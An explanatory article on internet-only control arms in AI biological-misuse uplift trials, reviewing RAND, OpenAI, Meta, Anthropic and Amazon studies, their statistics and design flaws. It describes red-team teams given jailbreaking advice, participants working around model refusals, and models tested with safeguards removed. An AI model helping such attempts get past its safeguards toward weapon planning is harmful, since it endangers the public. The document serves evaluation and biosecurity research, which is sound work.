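# Internet-only search as the control arm in AI misuse uplift trials

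## What an internet-only control arm is and why researchers use it

An internet-only control arm is a comparison group in an experiment on the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI). Its members attempt a task, such as writing a plan for a biological attack or working through a laboratory procedure, using web search and other online sources but no AI model. Members of the model arm attempt the same task with the same online sources plus an AI model. Researchers compare the two groups to estimate uplift, which is how much access to an AI model improves a person's performance on a task, measured against a stated alternative. The models tested are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large bodies of text and then answer questions and follow instructions in conversation.

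Companies use the results when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards to add. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners of the method and discussed 16 studies with them. Six of the studies dealt mainly with biology, and seven looked at worst-case misuse by an attacker. Organisations still use the term "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, the British government's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks bad actors might attempt, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used it for changes between versions of a model.

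### The quantity a trial estimates

Most of these experiments are randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who joins which arm. Take a single participant. She would reach some score with the web alone and some score, perhaps a different one, with the web and the model. The gap between those scores is her uplift, and nobody can observe it, because she does the task once and under one condition. What she would have achieved without the model is the counterfactual. The control arm supplies an estimate of it for the group as a whole. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in prior knowledge, diligence, skill at searching and everything else, so a gap between their averages larger than chance would produce comes from access to the model. The quantity is:

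uplift = (average performance with web and model) − (average performance with the web alone)

A benchmark, by contrast, puts a fixed set of questions to the model and scores its answers, with no human user involved. Suppose a model alone gets 80 of 100 questions right, people with the web get 75, and people with both get 83. The trial result is 8 points, even though the model scores 80 on its own. If the web held little on the subject and people with the web alone got only 20 right, the same model might produce a result of 60 points or more, because the alternative to using it would be worse.

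A person attempting the task could have the web, the model, both, or neither. The standard two-arm trial tests only the web alone and the two together, so it gives no estimate for someone who has a model but no web, such as a person running a downloaded model on an offline computer. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants, in which a small fraction of the model arm visited no websites or never used the model. Those who visited no websites came close to the model-only condition, but they did so by choice. People who choose to rely on a chatbot may differ from those who don't, so their scores can't supply the missing estimate.

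That freedom also means that a trial usually estimates the effect of having access to a model, which can be smaller than the effect of using it well. OpenAI acknowledged that its results might therefore understate the model's strength, but defended the choice by arguing that a real attacker might also overlook a useful tool. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. In the model arm, participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the words and word fragments that LLMs process).

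The average uplift can be negative, which is why Paskov and colleagues call "uplift study" a misnomer. It also doesn't show how the gain is distributed. An average gain of 10 points could mean that everyone improved a little or that a tenth of the group improved enormously. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for studying how uplift comes about and how different people work with an AI system, instead of treating a trial as a single test. This argument has some force for misuse, where the worry is about the few who succeed.

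### How the comparison arose

The best-known early experiment had no control group. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without graduate training in science asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and other chatbots how to conceive, design and obtain an agent capable of causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens, pointed to published laboratory methods and suggested where a person without the skills might find help. Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, once scientists had credibly identified such agents. They acknowledged that the study was a "qualitative classroom exercise"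 without pre-registration, replicate prompts or detailed records.

In the exercise run by Soice and colleagues, no participant attempted the task without a chatbot. Much of the chatbots' output pointed to open scientific literature, and Soice and colleagues remarked that the suggested protocols were the ones an expert would identify. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so the exercise doesn't separate the chatbots' contribution from that of ordinary search. We therefore can't tell whether the chatbots saved the groups twenty minutes of reading or a month.

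In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues mainly objected that the classroom exercise lacked a "critical baseline", a comparison with what people could learn from sources on the internet. By then, RAND and OpenAI had each published a trial with that baseline, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had briefly reported another. Peppin and colleagues compared these trials with the classroom exercise, which had raised the alarm. RAND and OpenAI had found no statistically significant uplift, and Anthropic had found "minor" uplift of unclear significance. This pattern fits the view that much of the apparent danger came from information already on the web, but it is weak evidence because the four studies also differed in size, task, model and duration. The three later teams also did not arrive at the design independently, since the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon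 Scientific worked on all of their trials.

A document can be online and still be of no use to someone who doesn't know it exists or can't tell it from the bad advice around it. Some sceptics treated the question as closed without accounting for this. Peppin and colleagues quote the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that LLMs did not significantly increase the risk because they provided no information beyond what the internet already held. Anthropic made a similar point to the one above in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), arguing that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material and that a website can't help a reader who gets stuck. However, OpenAI looked through its participants' search histories and found that even quite dangerous information had been easier to find than it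 had expected. A control arm of real people makes this dispute measurable by showing how far people get with the web in the time available.

### Why the web serves as the alternative

Researchers use an internet-only control arm mainly because the trials inform a company's decision about whether to withhold a model. People would still have the web if the company withheld it, so the decision affects only the marginal risk, which is the risk that the model adds to what existing tools already make possible. If people with the web alone do just as well as people who also have the model, withholding it gains little, however alarming its answers look. One of the three design principles for OpenAI's trial was to measure improvement over existing resources.

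The companies' own safety rules also support using the internet as the baseline. Most large developers have published safety frameworks, which name the capabilities at which the company must add safeguards or hold a model back. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews the frameworks of five developers and guidance from the US standards institute NIST (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The paper's own definition, written for Amazon, defines material uplift as the increase in an adversary's capability over what "other publicly available research or tools" would allow, such as internet search, open literature and community forums.

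Taken literally, though, "publicly available tools" would include every chatbot that other companies already offer. Meta's framework, as Gupta and colleagues excerpt it, includes existing AI in its baseline, along with textbooks and the internet. An internet-only arm excludes these chatbots. If they help with the task, the arm is a weaker baseline than Meta's, and the trial will show a larger gain than a comparison with existing AI would. Gupta and colleagues gave their control participants a traditional search engine.

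Anthropic justifies an internet-only control by arguing that an AI model's usefulness should be measured against the "most easily accessible alternative", which it takes to be the internet. People looking for information on weapons once had to get hold of pamphlets and manuals, then moved to web search, and Anthropic expects them to turn to AI next, in place of the web. This argument assumes that attackers without AI would use the web, and that they can use it about as freely as trial participants can.

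Cost is another reason to use an internet-only arm. Trials with human participants are expensive, and OpenAI found that security requirements and participants' time accounted for most of the expense. An internet-only arm needs a browser and some supervision. Paskov and colleagues heard of studies that instead gave the comparison group human experts or alternative software, but experts charge for their time. Adding a third or fourth arm means either smaller groups or more participants. The median sample in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110, which gives 55 people per arm in a two-arm trial and 27 or 28 in a four-arm one. In biology, each extra participant is also one more person who has spent hours researching a biological threat, which is partly why OpenAI limited its sample.

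Web access is still not a neutral baseline. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues observed that people in any control group have some technology available, so the effect is "always relative to something".

### How common the design is

A table by Gupta and colleagues roughly supports the common claim that most uplift studies use an internet-only control. Of the eleven empirical CBRN studies with human participants it lists from 2023 to 2026, seven had an internet-only group: one trial each by RAND and OpenAI, three by Anthropic, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues themselves. Two had no control group, a 2023 classroom exercise and an earlier Amazon evaluation in which three experts scored a model's answers to 120 prompts. For the other two, a ten-person laboratory pilot and a study of 57 novices on computer-based biology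 tasks, the table does not specify what the comparison group could use.

So the claim holds for this field, where at least seven of the nine studies with a comparison group used a web comparison. The table explicitly names that comparison only for RAND and OpenAI, so the count relies on other accounts of the trials for the rest. The same paper's text also says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's early assessments had no control groups, which contradicts its own table. OpenAI's report supports the table, since half the participants were randomly assigned to use the internet alone. The table's eleven rows cover published work, and nine concern only or mainly biology. Paskov and colleagues found that what control groups could use varied widely across education, labour, software and security.

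### How researchers keep AI out of the control arm

Contamination, the use of an AI model by members of the control group against the rules, is a larger problem here than in medicine. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a control patient in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. OpenAI threatened to disqualify expert participants for any use of generative AI, including the AI features of search engines, and had a proctor watch their screens. Hong and colleagues relied on technical barriers. They supplied participants' laptops and phones, used firewalls on the devices and the network to block known AI sites and the AI summaries above search results, made forums read-only, turned off email and messaging, and logged searches. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use, in at most a quarter of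 sessions, and excluding them changed no conclusion. Contamination shrinks the measured difference between the arms. If one control participant in ten used the model and gained as much from it as the model arm did, the difference would fall by a tenth. Practitioners also suggested to Paskov and colleagues that trials schedule the two arms separately and offer an amnesty at the end, when participants can confess without penalty and researchers can drop their data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for model evaluations, points out that blocking chatbots does not keep out web pages written with AI. This is a problem for trials that promise the control group the online resources of 2023, from before AI spread through search.

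### Why the control group's success rate matters

Researchers report the gap between the arms in several ways, and the choice can change how large the gap looks. When the outcome is success or failure, the difference is the model arm's success rate minus the control arm's, in percentage points. The risk ratio is the model arm's success rate divided by the control arm's. The odds ratio is the model arm's odds of success divided by the control arm's, where odds are the number of successes per failure. In the following invented example, access to a model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points on each of three tasks.

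| Task | Web alone | Web and model | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Easy | 85% | 95% | 10 points | 1.1 | 3.4 |

In each case, ten more people in every hundred succeed, which triples the success rate on the hard task and raises it by an eighth on the easy one. The odds ratio is 3.4 for both tasks. It is close to the risk ratio when success is rare but moves away from it as success becomes more common, so it would be a serious mistake to read 3.4 on the easy task as "more than three times as likely to succeed".

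In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 68.8 per cent of the model arm and 55.3 per cent of the internet-only arm succeeded at the cell culture task. The difference of 13.5 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.25 and an odds ratio of about 1.8. Risk ratios are unstable when very few people succeed. Four of 77 people in the model arm completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of 76 in the control arm, for a risk ratio of 0.79. One more success in the model arm would have raised the ratio to 0.99.

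These properties also affect decision rules. Gupta and colleagues require a statistically significant gain of at least 10 per cent of a metric's range. All three invented tasks would meet that size requirement, but only the hard one would meet a rule that required a doubling. Anthropic has used a rule of that kind. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), its expert trials gave ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, against a threshold of 2 fixed in advance. When scores have a maximum, the control group's average limits the ratio. If people with the web alone average 60 per cent of the available marks, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67. Near the threshold, a small change in the control group's score can change the result. If the people without Claude had scored 1.5 per cent lower and the model arm's score had stayed the same, the ratio of 1.97 would have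 been 2.

A small ratio is not always reassuring, either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and groups with similar resources may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level. A modest improvement could still matter more in their hands, since they have the specialists, data and equipment to act on it.

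## Plan-writing trials of 2024 by RAND and OpenAI

In late January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a trial in which people researched biological attacks with or without an AI model. RAND tested two unnamed LLMs from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Neither organisation found a statistically significant difference between the model arm and the internet-only arm.

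These results come from models that are now long out of date. In Anthropic's later expert trials of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, for example, scores were nearly twice as high with the model as without it. Writing for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that newer models do raise the risk, although they rely on case studies rather than a controlled trial. The 2024 trials are still useful for studying the control arm, because both research teams explained its rules and commented on how much the web already offered.

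### How RAND ran its trial

RAND announced the work as a preliminary study in October 2023, in a policy newsletter item titled *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the final results three months later in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Their study used red teams, groups of experts who play the part of attackers. Twenty-seven researchers from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific formed 15 teams of three.

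Twelve of these teams made up the main comparison. Mouton and colleagues gave each team a scenario that specified the attackers' aims, location, target population and resources. The attackers in the four scenarios were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region and a private military company. Four teams, one per scenario, had only the web, four had the web and a model called LLM A, and four had the web and a model called LLM B. Participants were randomly assigned as whole teams rather than individually, so for statistical purposes the trial has 12 results rather than 36.

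Each team had seven weeks to write an operational plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it, for a team total of up to 240 hours. Mouton and colleagues suggested that a team should include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone with LLM experience. The LLM specialist on a web-only team presumably had little chance to use that experience, so the teams with LLM access may have started with slightly more usable expertise.

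Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans' feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans independently, then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained their reasoning, the expert who had given the highest score replied, and everyone then scored the plan again. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score. This penalises lopsided plans, since scores of 5 and 1 give 2.2 while two scores of 3 give 3.0. One team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37.

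### RAND's null result

The viability scores of the twelve teams were as follows.

| Scenario | Web alone | Web and LLM A | Web and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with access to a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the web-only teams. If model access made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 times in 100 (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points above the web-only average (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points below it (p = 0.25).

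The p-value of 0.64 leaves open the possibility that the models helped. The twelve scores in the table give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues put the smallest difference they could have detected at about 1.0 point, an eighth of the scale, but a true effect of that size would have reached significance only about half the time. They also estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would require a sample ten times as large. This looks optimistic, because random noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many teams would lower the limit only to about 0.3.

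The control arm had four teams, so each supplied a quarter of the baseline. The web-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, which none of the other 14 teams did. It scored lowest of the four control teams and below both model teams in its scenario. Mouton and colleagues suspected that it had underperformed. Without scenario 4, the model teams' deficit grows from 0.22 to 0.57 points. Chance could still produce a deficit that large, but the change shows how much one unenthusiastic control team could affect the comparison.

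Splitting the scores by subject showed no clear effect either. The model teams scored 0.75 points lower on biology (p = 0.37) and 0.31 points higher on operations (p = 0.41). The largest gain was 0.88 points, for LLM A on operations (p = 0.14). Mouton and colleagues read the chat logs and found no conclusive evidence that this gain came from anything the model told the teams.

No team, with or without a model, produced a plan that reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale. Mouton and colleagues offered three possible reasons: the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the study's limits may have prevented realistic planning, or such attacks may simply be very hard to plan. They noted that either of the first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous. They still concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what LLMs of that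 period could assist with. They also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", a statement that a study of twelve teams supports much better than it supports the conclusion about what LLMs could do.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to a broader claim that accompanied RAND's report, that LLMs did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He noted that the trial tested only plan-writing. He also criticised RAND for not naming the models, because without the names other researchers can't tell whether a different result comes from a different model.

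### What the teams reported about the models and the web

In debriefings, several of RAND's model teams described the web as the better source. A team with LLM A reported that the model saved time but offered nothing beyond the literature, and that a single paper could supply "90 percent" of what they needed. Another had more success with the web, and a third "defaulted to using Google instead". The fourth got a decent amount of information from the model but still checked it with Google.

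These comments partly reflect the models' safeguards. All teams had received a two-page guide that included advice on jailbreaking (phrasing requests so that a model ignores its restrictions), but LLM A still refused many detailed questions, and its users then went back to searching the web. For much of the exercise, the teams with LLM A were therefore working in roughly the same way as the control teams, so similar scores are unsurprising. The finding doesn't carry over to a model without restrictions, which Mouton and colleagues did not test.

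LLM B answered more readily, but its useful material came in small pieces that users had to check. One team thought the model might be "a net neutral" after counting the time spent checking. Another team was pleased with LLM B and believed it had given them what they needed, but they received the lowest score of the twelve. Participants' satisfaction was therefore a poor guide to whether a model had improved their work. The judges, unlike the teams, compared the finished plans with plans that people had written using only the web.

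The time allowed may also explain part of the null result. If a model mainly speeds up reading, people without it can catch up by reading more in their 80 hours each, and a score for the quality of the finished plan doesn't measure the hours saved. RAND's design could have missed this kind of benefit even with many more teams.

### The three additional teams

RAND also ran three teams with different backgrounds, all working on scenario 3 with access to a model. Two "crimson" teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs. A "black" team knew LLMs very well but lacked biological or operational experience. RAND added the black team during the study, after seeing other teams struggle to get useful answers.

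| Team on scenario 3 | Web alone | Web and LLM A | Web and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Crimson | none | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Black | none | none | 5.24 |

The crimson teams' plans ranked lowest and third lowest of all 15. The black team's plan scored highest, with almost double the 2.81 average of the two ordinary model teams on the same scenario and about 1.5 times the score of the web-only team. The scores of three teams with the same scenario and the same model, LLM B, spanned four points, while the average gap between the arms of the main comparison was 0.22. Mouton and colleagues concluded that team composition seemed to account for more of the variation than LLM access.

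The black team's result is less certain than it looks in the table. The team started and finished later than the others, and four experts scored its plan instead of eight. Its plan also skipped the group discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A reduction of that size would put the black team at about 4.7, still well above the other teams on scenario 3 but below the 5.11 that an ordinary team with LLM A earned on scenario 2.

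The black team's method matters more for the control arm than its exact rank. RAND had recruited its members for their skill at jailbreaking, but the chat logs and interviews showed that this skill had not affected the result. Mouton and colleagues attributed the biological score mainly to diligent reading and "adept interpretation" of published research on modified pathogens. (Walsh describes this as literature about the models, which seems to be a slip.) The team also did not depend on the model for the central tactics of its plan. The best plan in the trial therefore came from people who lacked a background in biology but found and used the academic literature well, as a web-only team might also have done.

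This suggests, but doesn't prove, that search skill, the ability to find, judge and combine online sources for a task, can matter more than a weak model. There was only one black team, nobody had measured its members' search skill beforehand, and no black or crimson team worked with the web alone. We therefore don't know how the black team would have done without LLM B, or whether the crimson teams would have done even worse without their models. The crimson teams' poor scores are evidence against the idea that these models could turn complete beginners into competent planners, but they don't show how much the models helped.

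RAND's wider claim about team composition also compares the spread between individual teams, including three that RAND had picked for being unusual, with the difference between two averages, which is a different quantity. Teams can vary widely even when a model gives each of them a modest boost. A fair comparison of the effects of composition and model access would need several teams of each background in both arms.

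### How OpenAI ran its trial

OpenAI tested individuals in short sessions instead of teams over several weeks. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, it randomly assigned 25 people to use the web alone and 25 to use the web and GPT-4, so that each arm had the same number of experts.

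Every participant attempted five written tasks in random order. Gryphon Scientific designed them around five stages of creating a biological threat: coming up with the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. Each task dealt with a different agent and process, so nobody could join the answers into a working plan. Walsh's criticism that the trial used "just one threat scenario" therefore seems mistaken, although five narrow tasks cover much less than a full plan.

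Participants worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours. The median time spent was 3.03 hours for experts and 3.16 for students, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. Participants might still have worked differently if they had known they had a month.

A virology specialist from Gryphon scored the answers without knowing whether the writer had used a model. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI ran an automated check. Accuracy measured whether an answer included the key steps of a task, and completeness measured whether it included the details needed to carry them out, both on a scale of 1 to 10. OpenAI also measured innovation, time taken and how hard participants found each task.

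The accuracy score weighted early steps heavily. Someone who missed a preliminary step received no credit for the later steps in that part of the task, since a real attempt would already have failed. Walsh noted that a person who made one early mistake could score about as low as someone who found nothing. Web-only participants had to assemble their answers from several sources, so missing one page could leave them with a low score even if the rest of their search was good.

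Experts in the model arm received a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while students received the standard version with its safeguards. By one count, refusals or technical errors appeared in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the experts'. Students also spent noticeable time trying to get around the safeguards. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools.

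### What OpenAI found

On average, participants with GPT-4 scored higher than those with the web alone in both groups.

| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Without refusals | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | Standard | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant under the test OpenAI used. OpenAI called the uplift at most "mild" and said the model might improve experts' access to information, but that the evidence was inconclusive. It found no reduction in the time taken, no clear difference in how hard the tasks felt, and low scores for innovation in both arms.

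OpenAI reports these averages without margins of error, but a footnote to the accuracy result allows a rough estimate. According to the footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had run only that test. OpenAI does not specify which group this applies to. If it applies to the experts, an ordinary one-sided test with 25 people per arm requires the gain to be at least 1.68 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the average). The standard error would then be at most 0.52 points, and a 90 per cent confidence interval around 0.88 would lie between zero and about 1.8. No similar bound is available for the students or for completeness.

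Experts used the version of the model without refusals, so their larger gain could come from their knowledge of biology, the unrestricted model, or both. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups because the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25.

Contamination could also have reduced the students' gain. OpenAI watched the experts' screens, placed them in a secure facility and took their phones. It describes these measures only for the experts, although students also worked in supervised sessions and faced disqualification for using AI. The students, who had less physical monitoring, were also more used to chatbots. Around half of them used LLMs every day outside the trial, compared with very few of the experts. This is a weakness in the design, but OpenAI reported no violations.

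Some of the measured gain in completeness could come from how the answers were written and not from better access to information. Answers from the model arm tended to be longer, and OpenAI suggested that LLMs write out many relevant details, while people searching the web do not always record every detail they find. A control participant might have read the missing detail and understood its importance but left it out of the answer.

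OpenAI suggested several reasons why it saw a possible benefit when RAND did not. It had used a model without refusals for the experts, tested more people, scored differently, and had participants work alone for a much shorter time. Any of these could explain the difference. The results also overlap statistically, since neither trial could detect a small effect, so the difference may be due to chance.

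### The dispute over OpenAI's significance test

OpenAI tested every outcome for every task in each group. Five outcomes, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 made no difference and OpenAI used the usual 5 per cent threshold for each test, two or three of the 50 would, on average, look significant by chance. OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction to guard against this, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all 50, a result had to reach a p-value of 0.001 instead of 0.05. With 25 people per arm, that requires a gap between the arms nearly twice as large as a single test at 0.05 would.

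Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that this was the wrong test, because the correction suits a researcher who searches through many unrelated comparisons with no clear prediction. He thought OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to an LLM makes people more accurate, and needed one test to answer it. He believed OpenAI had understated the risk, probably by accident. He also complained that OpenAI had not named its statistical test, although the report's appendix now identifies one-sided t-tests and the Mann-Whitney test, which gave the same results.

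Marcus's main objection is persuasive. Treating fifty tests as equally important does not fit the purpose of the trial, and a threshold of 0.001 makes it very easy to miss a real effect in a group of 50. However, choosing total accuracy as the only test after seeing the results is also a problem, because accuracy showed the largest gain for experts. Researchers avoid this by registering their main test before collecting data, and Marcus himself called for a larger trial of experts with a single preregistered test.

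His additional arguments are weaker. He pointed out that on all five tasks, more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses landing the same way, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not like independent coin tosses. If chance had put slightly better researchers in the model arm, they would probably have done better on several tasks at once.

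Marcus also highlighted the task of preparing the agent, on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of 25 who had only the web. He described the model arm as four times more likely to succeed. The ratio is correct, but only five people reached that score. If the model had no effect, at least four of the five would be in the model arm by chance about 17% of the time. OpenAI found no significant difference in high scores on any single task or across all tasks combined, although it called the combined effect for experts moderately large. Marcus also criticised this analysis, arguing that dividing people at a threshold discards information about how well they did.

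OpenAI seems not to have published a reply to Marcus. It had already conceded part of his case in its report, both in the footnote and in a warning that missing a real danger may be worse than a false alarm. Walsh later repeated that the result would have been significant without the correction, and added that a larger sample could have made the same difference significant even with it.

Press coverage that presented the trial as reassuring overstated the results. OpenAI had found a possible gain for experts, anywhere from negligible to substantial, and had not established that the web alone was just as good.

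### What the internet-only groups could use

Neither trial gave its control group everything that a determined person might consult. The researchers described the following conditions.

| | RAND | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks | Up to five hours |
| Permitted sources | English-language web sources | Search engines, online databases, articles and prior knowledge |
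| Stated bans | Print, the dark web and sources in other languages | All generative AI, including AI features in search engines |
| Paid journals | No stated rule | Articles allowed, but no stated rule on subscriptions |
| Forums | No stated rule | Reading apparently allowed, but training discouraged posting |
| Other people | Two teammates, with no stated rule on outsiders | Individual work, with an instruction not to discuss the tasks |
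| Search skill | Not measured | Not measured |

The missing rule on paid journals matters because RAND's highest-scoring team relied on academic literature. A university or RAND subscription gives researchers access to papers that are otherwise behind a paywall. If participants used such subscriptions, the web-only arm represents attackers with unusually good access to research. If they did not, a model trained on some of those papers might have appeared more useful than it would to someone who could read them. RAND's ban on print had a similar effect because it excluded paper textbooks whose contents an LLM might have learned.

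The trials also had different rules on getting help from other people, although both control arms were labeled "internet-only". RAND's participants could ask two colleagues with different expertise, which gave the control teams some of the help that a person working alone might seek from a chatbot. OpenAI's participants worked alone under confidentiality agreements. They could presumably read an old forum discussion, but asking a new question about the task would have conflicted with their instructions. Outside a trial, a person who gets stuck would often ask someone, but in OpenAI's trial only participants in the model arm could ask for help, and only from the model.

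Both organisations also put more effort into preparing people to use LLMs than to use the web. To help participants get the most from the model, OpenAI gave everyone training on prompts and common errors, time to practise and a chance to question experts. RAND's guide for its teams covered similar topics. Neither organisation describes a matching lesson in literature searching. If a short lesson would have helped the control group as much as prompt training helped the model group, the comparison favoured the model. The lack of a lesson may have made little difference to PhD biologists and professional researchers, who search the literature as part of their jobs, but it is more likely to have affected OpenAI's students.

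Neither trial measured search skill before the tasks began, so no one can check whether the two arms were equally good at searching or whether poor searchers gained more from a model. In trials this small, chance could easily have produced an imbalance. OpenAI came closer to having useful data because it recorded participants' searches and counted the pages they visited. People with GPT-4 visited fewer pages per question, which indicates that the model replaced some searching. But page counts are a poor measure of skill, since a good searcher may need fewer pages than a bad one. OpenAI also asked how often participants normally used LLMs and found no effect on accuracy, though it warned that the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

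### How the researchers judged the web baseline

Mouton and colleagues distinguished "unfortunate" model outputs, which were potentially problematic, from "harmful" ones, which would substantially increase the danger an attacker posed. They found several unfortunate outputs and no harmful ones. For four of the more worrying examples, they pointed to comparable information on public-health websites, in journals or in popular media. This shows only that the information was online. The web-only teams' scores are better evidence of whether people could find and use it, but there were only four such teams.

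OpenAI drew a firmer conclusion about the web than about GPT-4. Dangerous information had proved easy to find online, yet biological terrorism has been rare. OpenAI reasoned that the main obstacle was more likely to be access to a laboratory or training in fields such as microbiology. It warned that this could change if more people gained access to cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers.

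## Later plan-writing trials by Meta, Anthropic and Amazon

From 2024 to 2026, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon also tested whether a model helps people write attack plans, and each gave its control group web access but no AI model. Meta found no significant effect. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, people who had Claude scored 1.7 to 2.5 times as high as people with the web alone. Amazon studied four kinds of weapon and found a gain that met its standard for only one. The trials also differed in tasks, time limits, participants and scoring, so better models are only one possible reason for the different results.

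### Meta's null result

Meta described its trial in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on a family of models that anyone can download. Pairs of participants had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the web, while others also had a Llama 3 model, which Meta had equipped with web search and a library of relevant scientific papers. Experts scored the plans, and Meta found no significant difference between the arms. (The same report covers a separate cyber trial.)

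Meta's control pairs had only six hours, so extra reading time is less likely to explain this null result than RAND's. However, Meta published neither the groups' scores nor the number of participants, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the trial could have missed.

### Anthropic's trials of acquisition planning

Anthropic reports its trials in system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe how they tested them. The card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, describes two trials in which participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had "basic internet resources". The model group also had Claude with its safeguards removed, so refusals did not push people back to the web as they had in RAND's trial. Everyone could use any software, but Anthropic gave no advice on how to use it. One trial recruited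 outsiders through the company Sepal, and the other used Anthropic's own staff. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with groups of 8 to 10 outside participants who had up to two days. The table gives the average scores from both cards. Its last column shows what the ratio would have been if the model group had averaged a perfect score.

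| Model and participants | Web alone | Web and Claude | Difference | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outsiders | 24% | 50% | 26 points | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, staff | 27% | 57% | 30 points | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, outsiders | 25% | 42% | 17 points | 1.70 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, outsiders | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.53 | 4.0 |

The two Claude 4 results are good evidence that the choice of model matters, because Anthropic compared both models with the same control group on the same task. Participants gained more than twice as many points with Opus 4 as with Sonnet 4. Part of that gap may be because Anthropic tested an early version of Sonnet 4, which it thought was probably less capable than the final one.

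Comparisons with older trials are harder to interpret. In a footnote to its 2025 essay on biological risk, Anthropic contrasted its results with a 2023 experiment, evidently RAND's, that found no significant difference between plans written with LLMs and those written with the web. Anthropic attributed the change to better models. That is plausible, but RAND's trial also differed in team size, working time and how often a model refused to answer.

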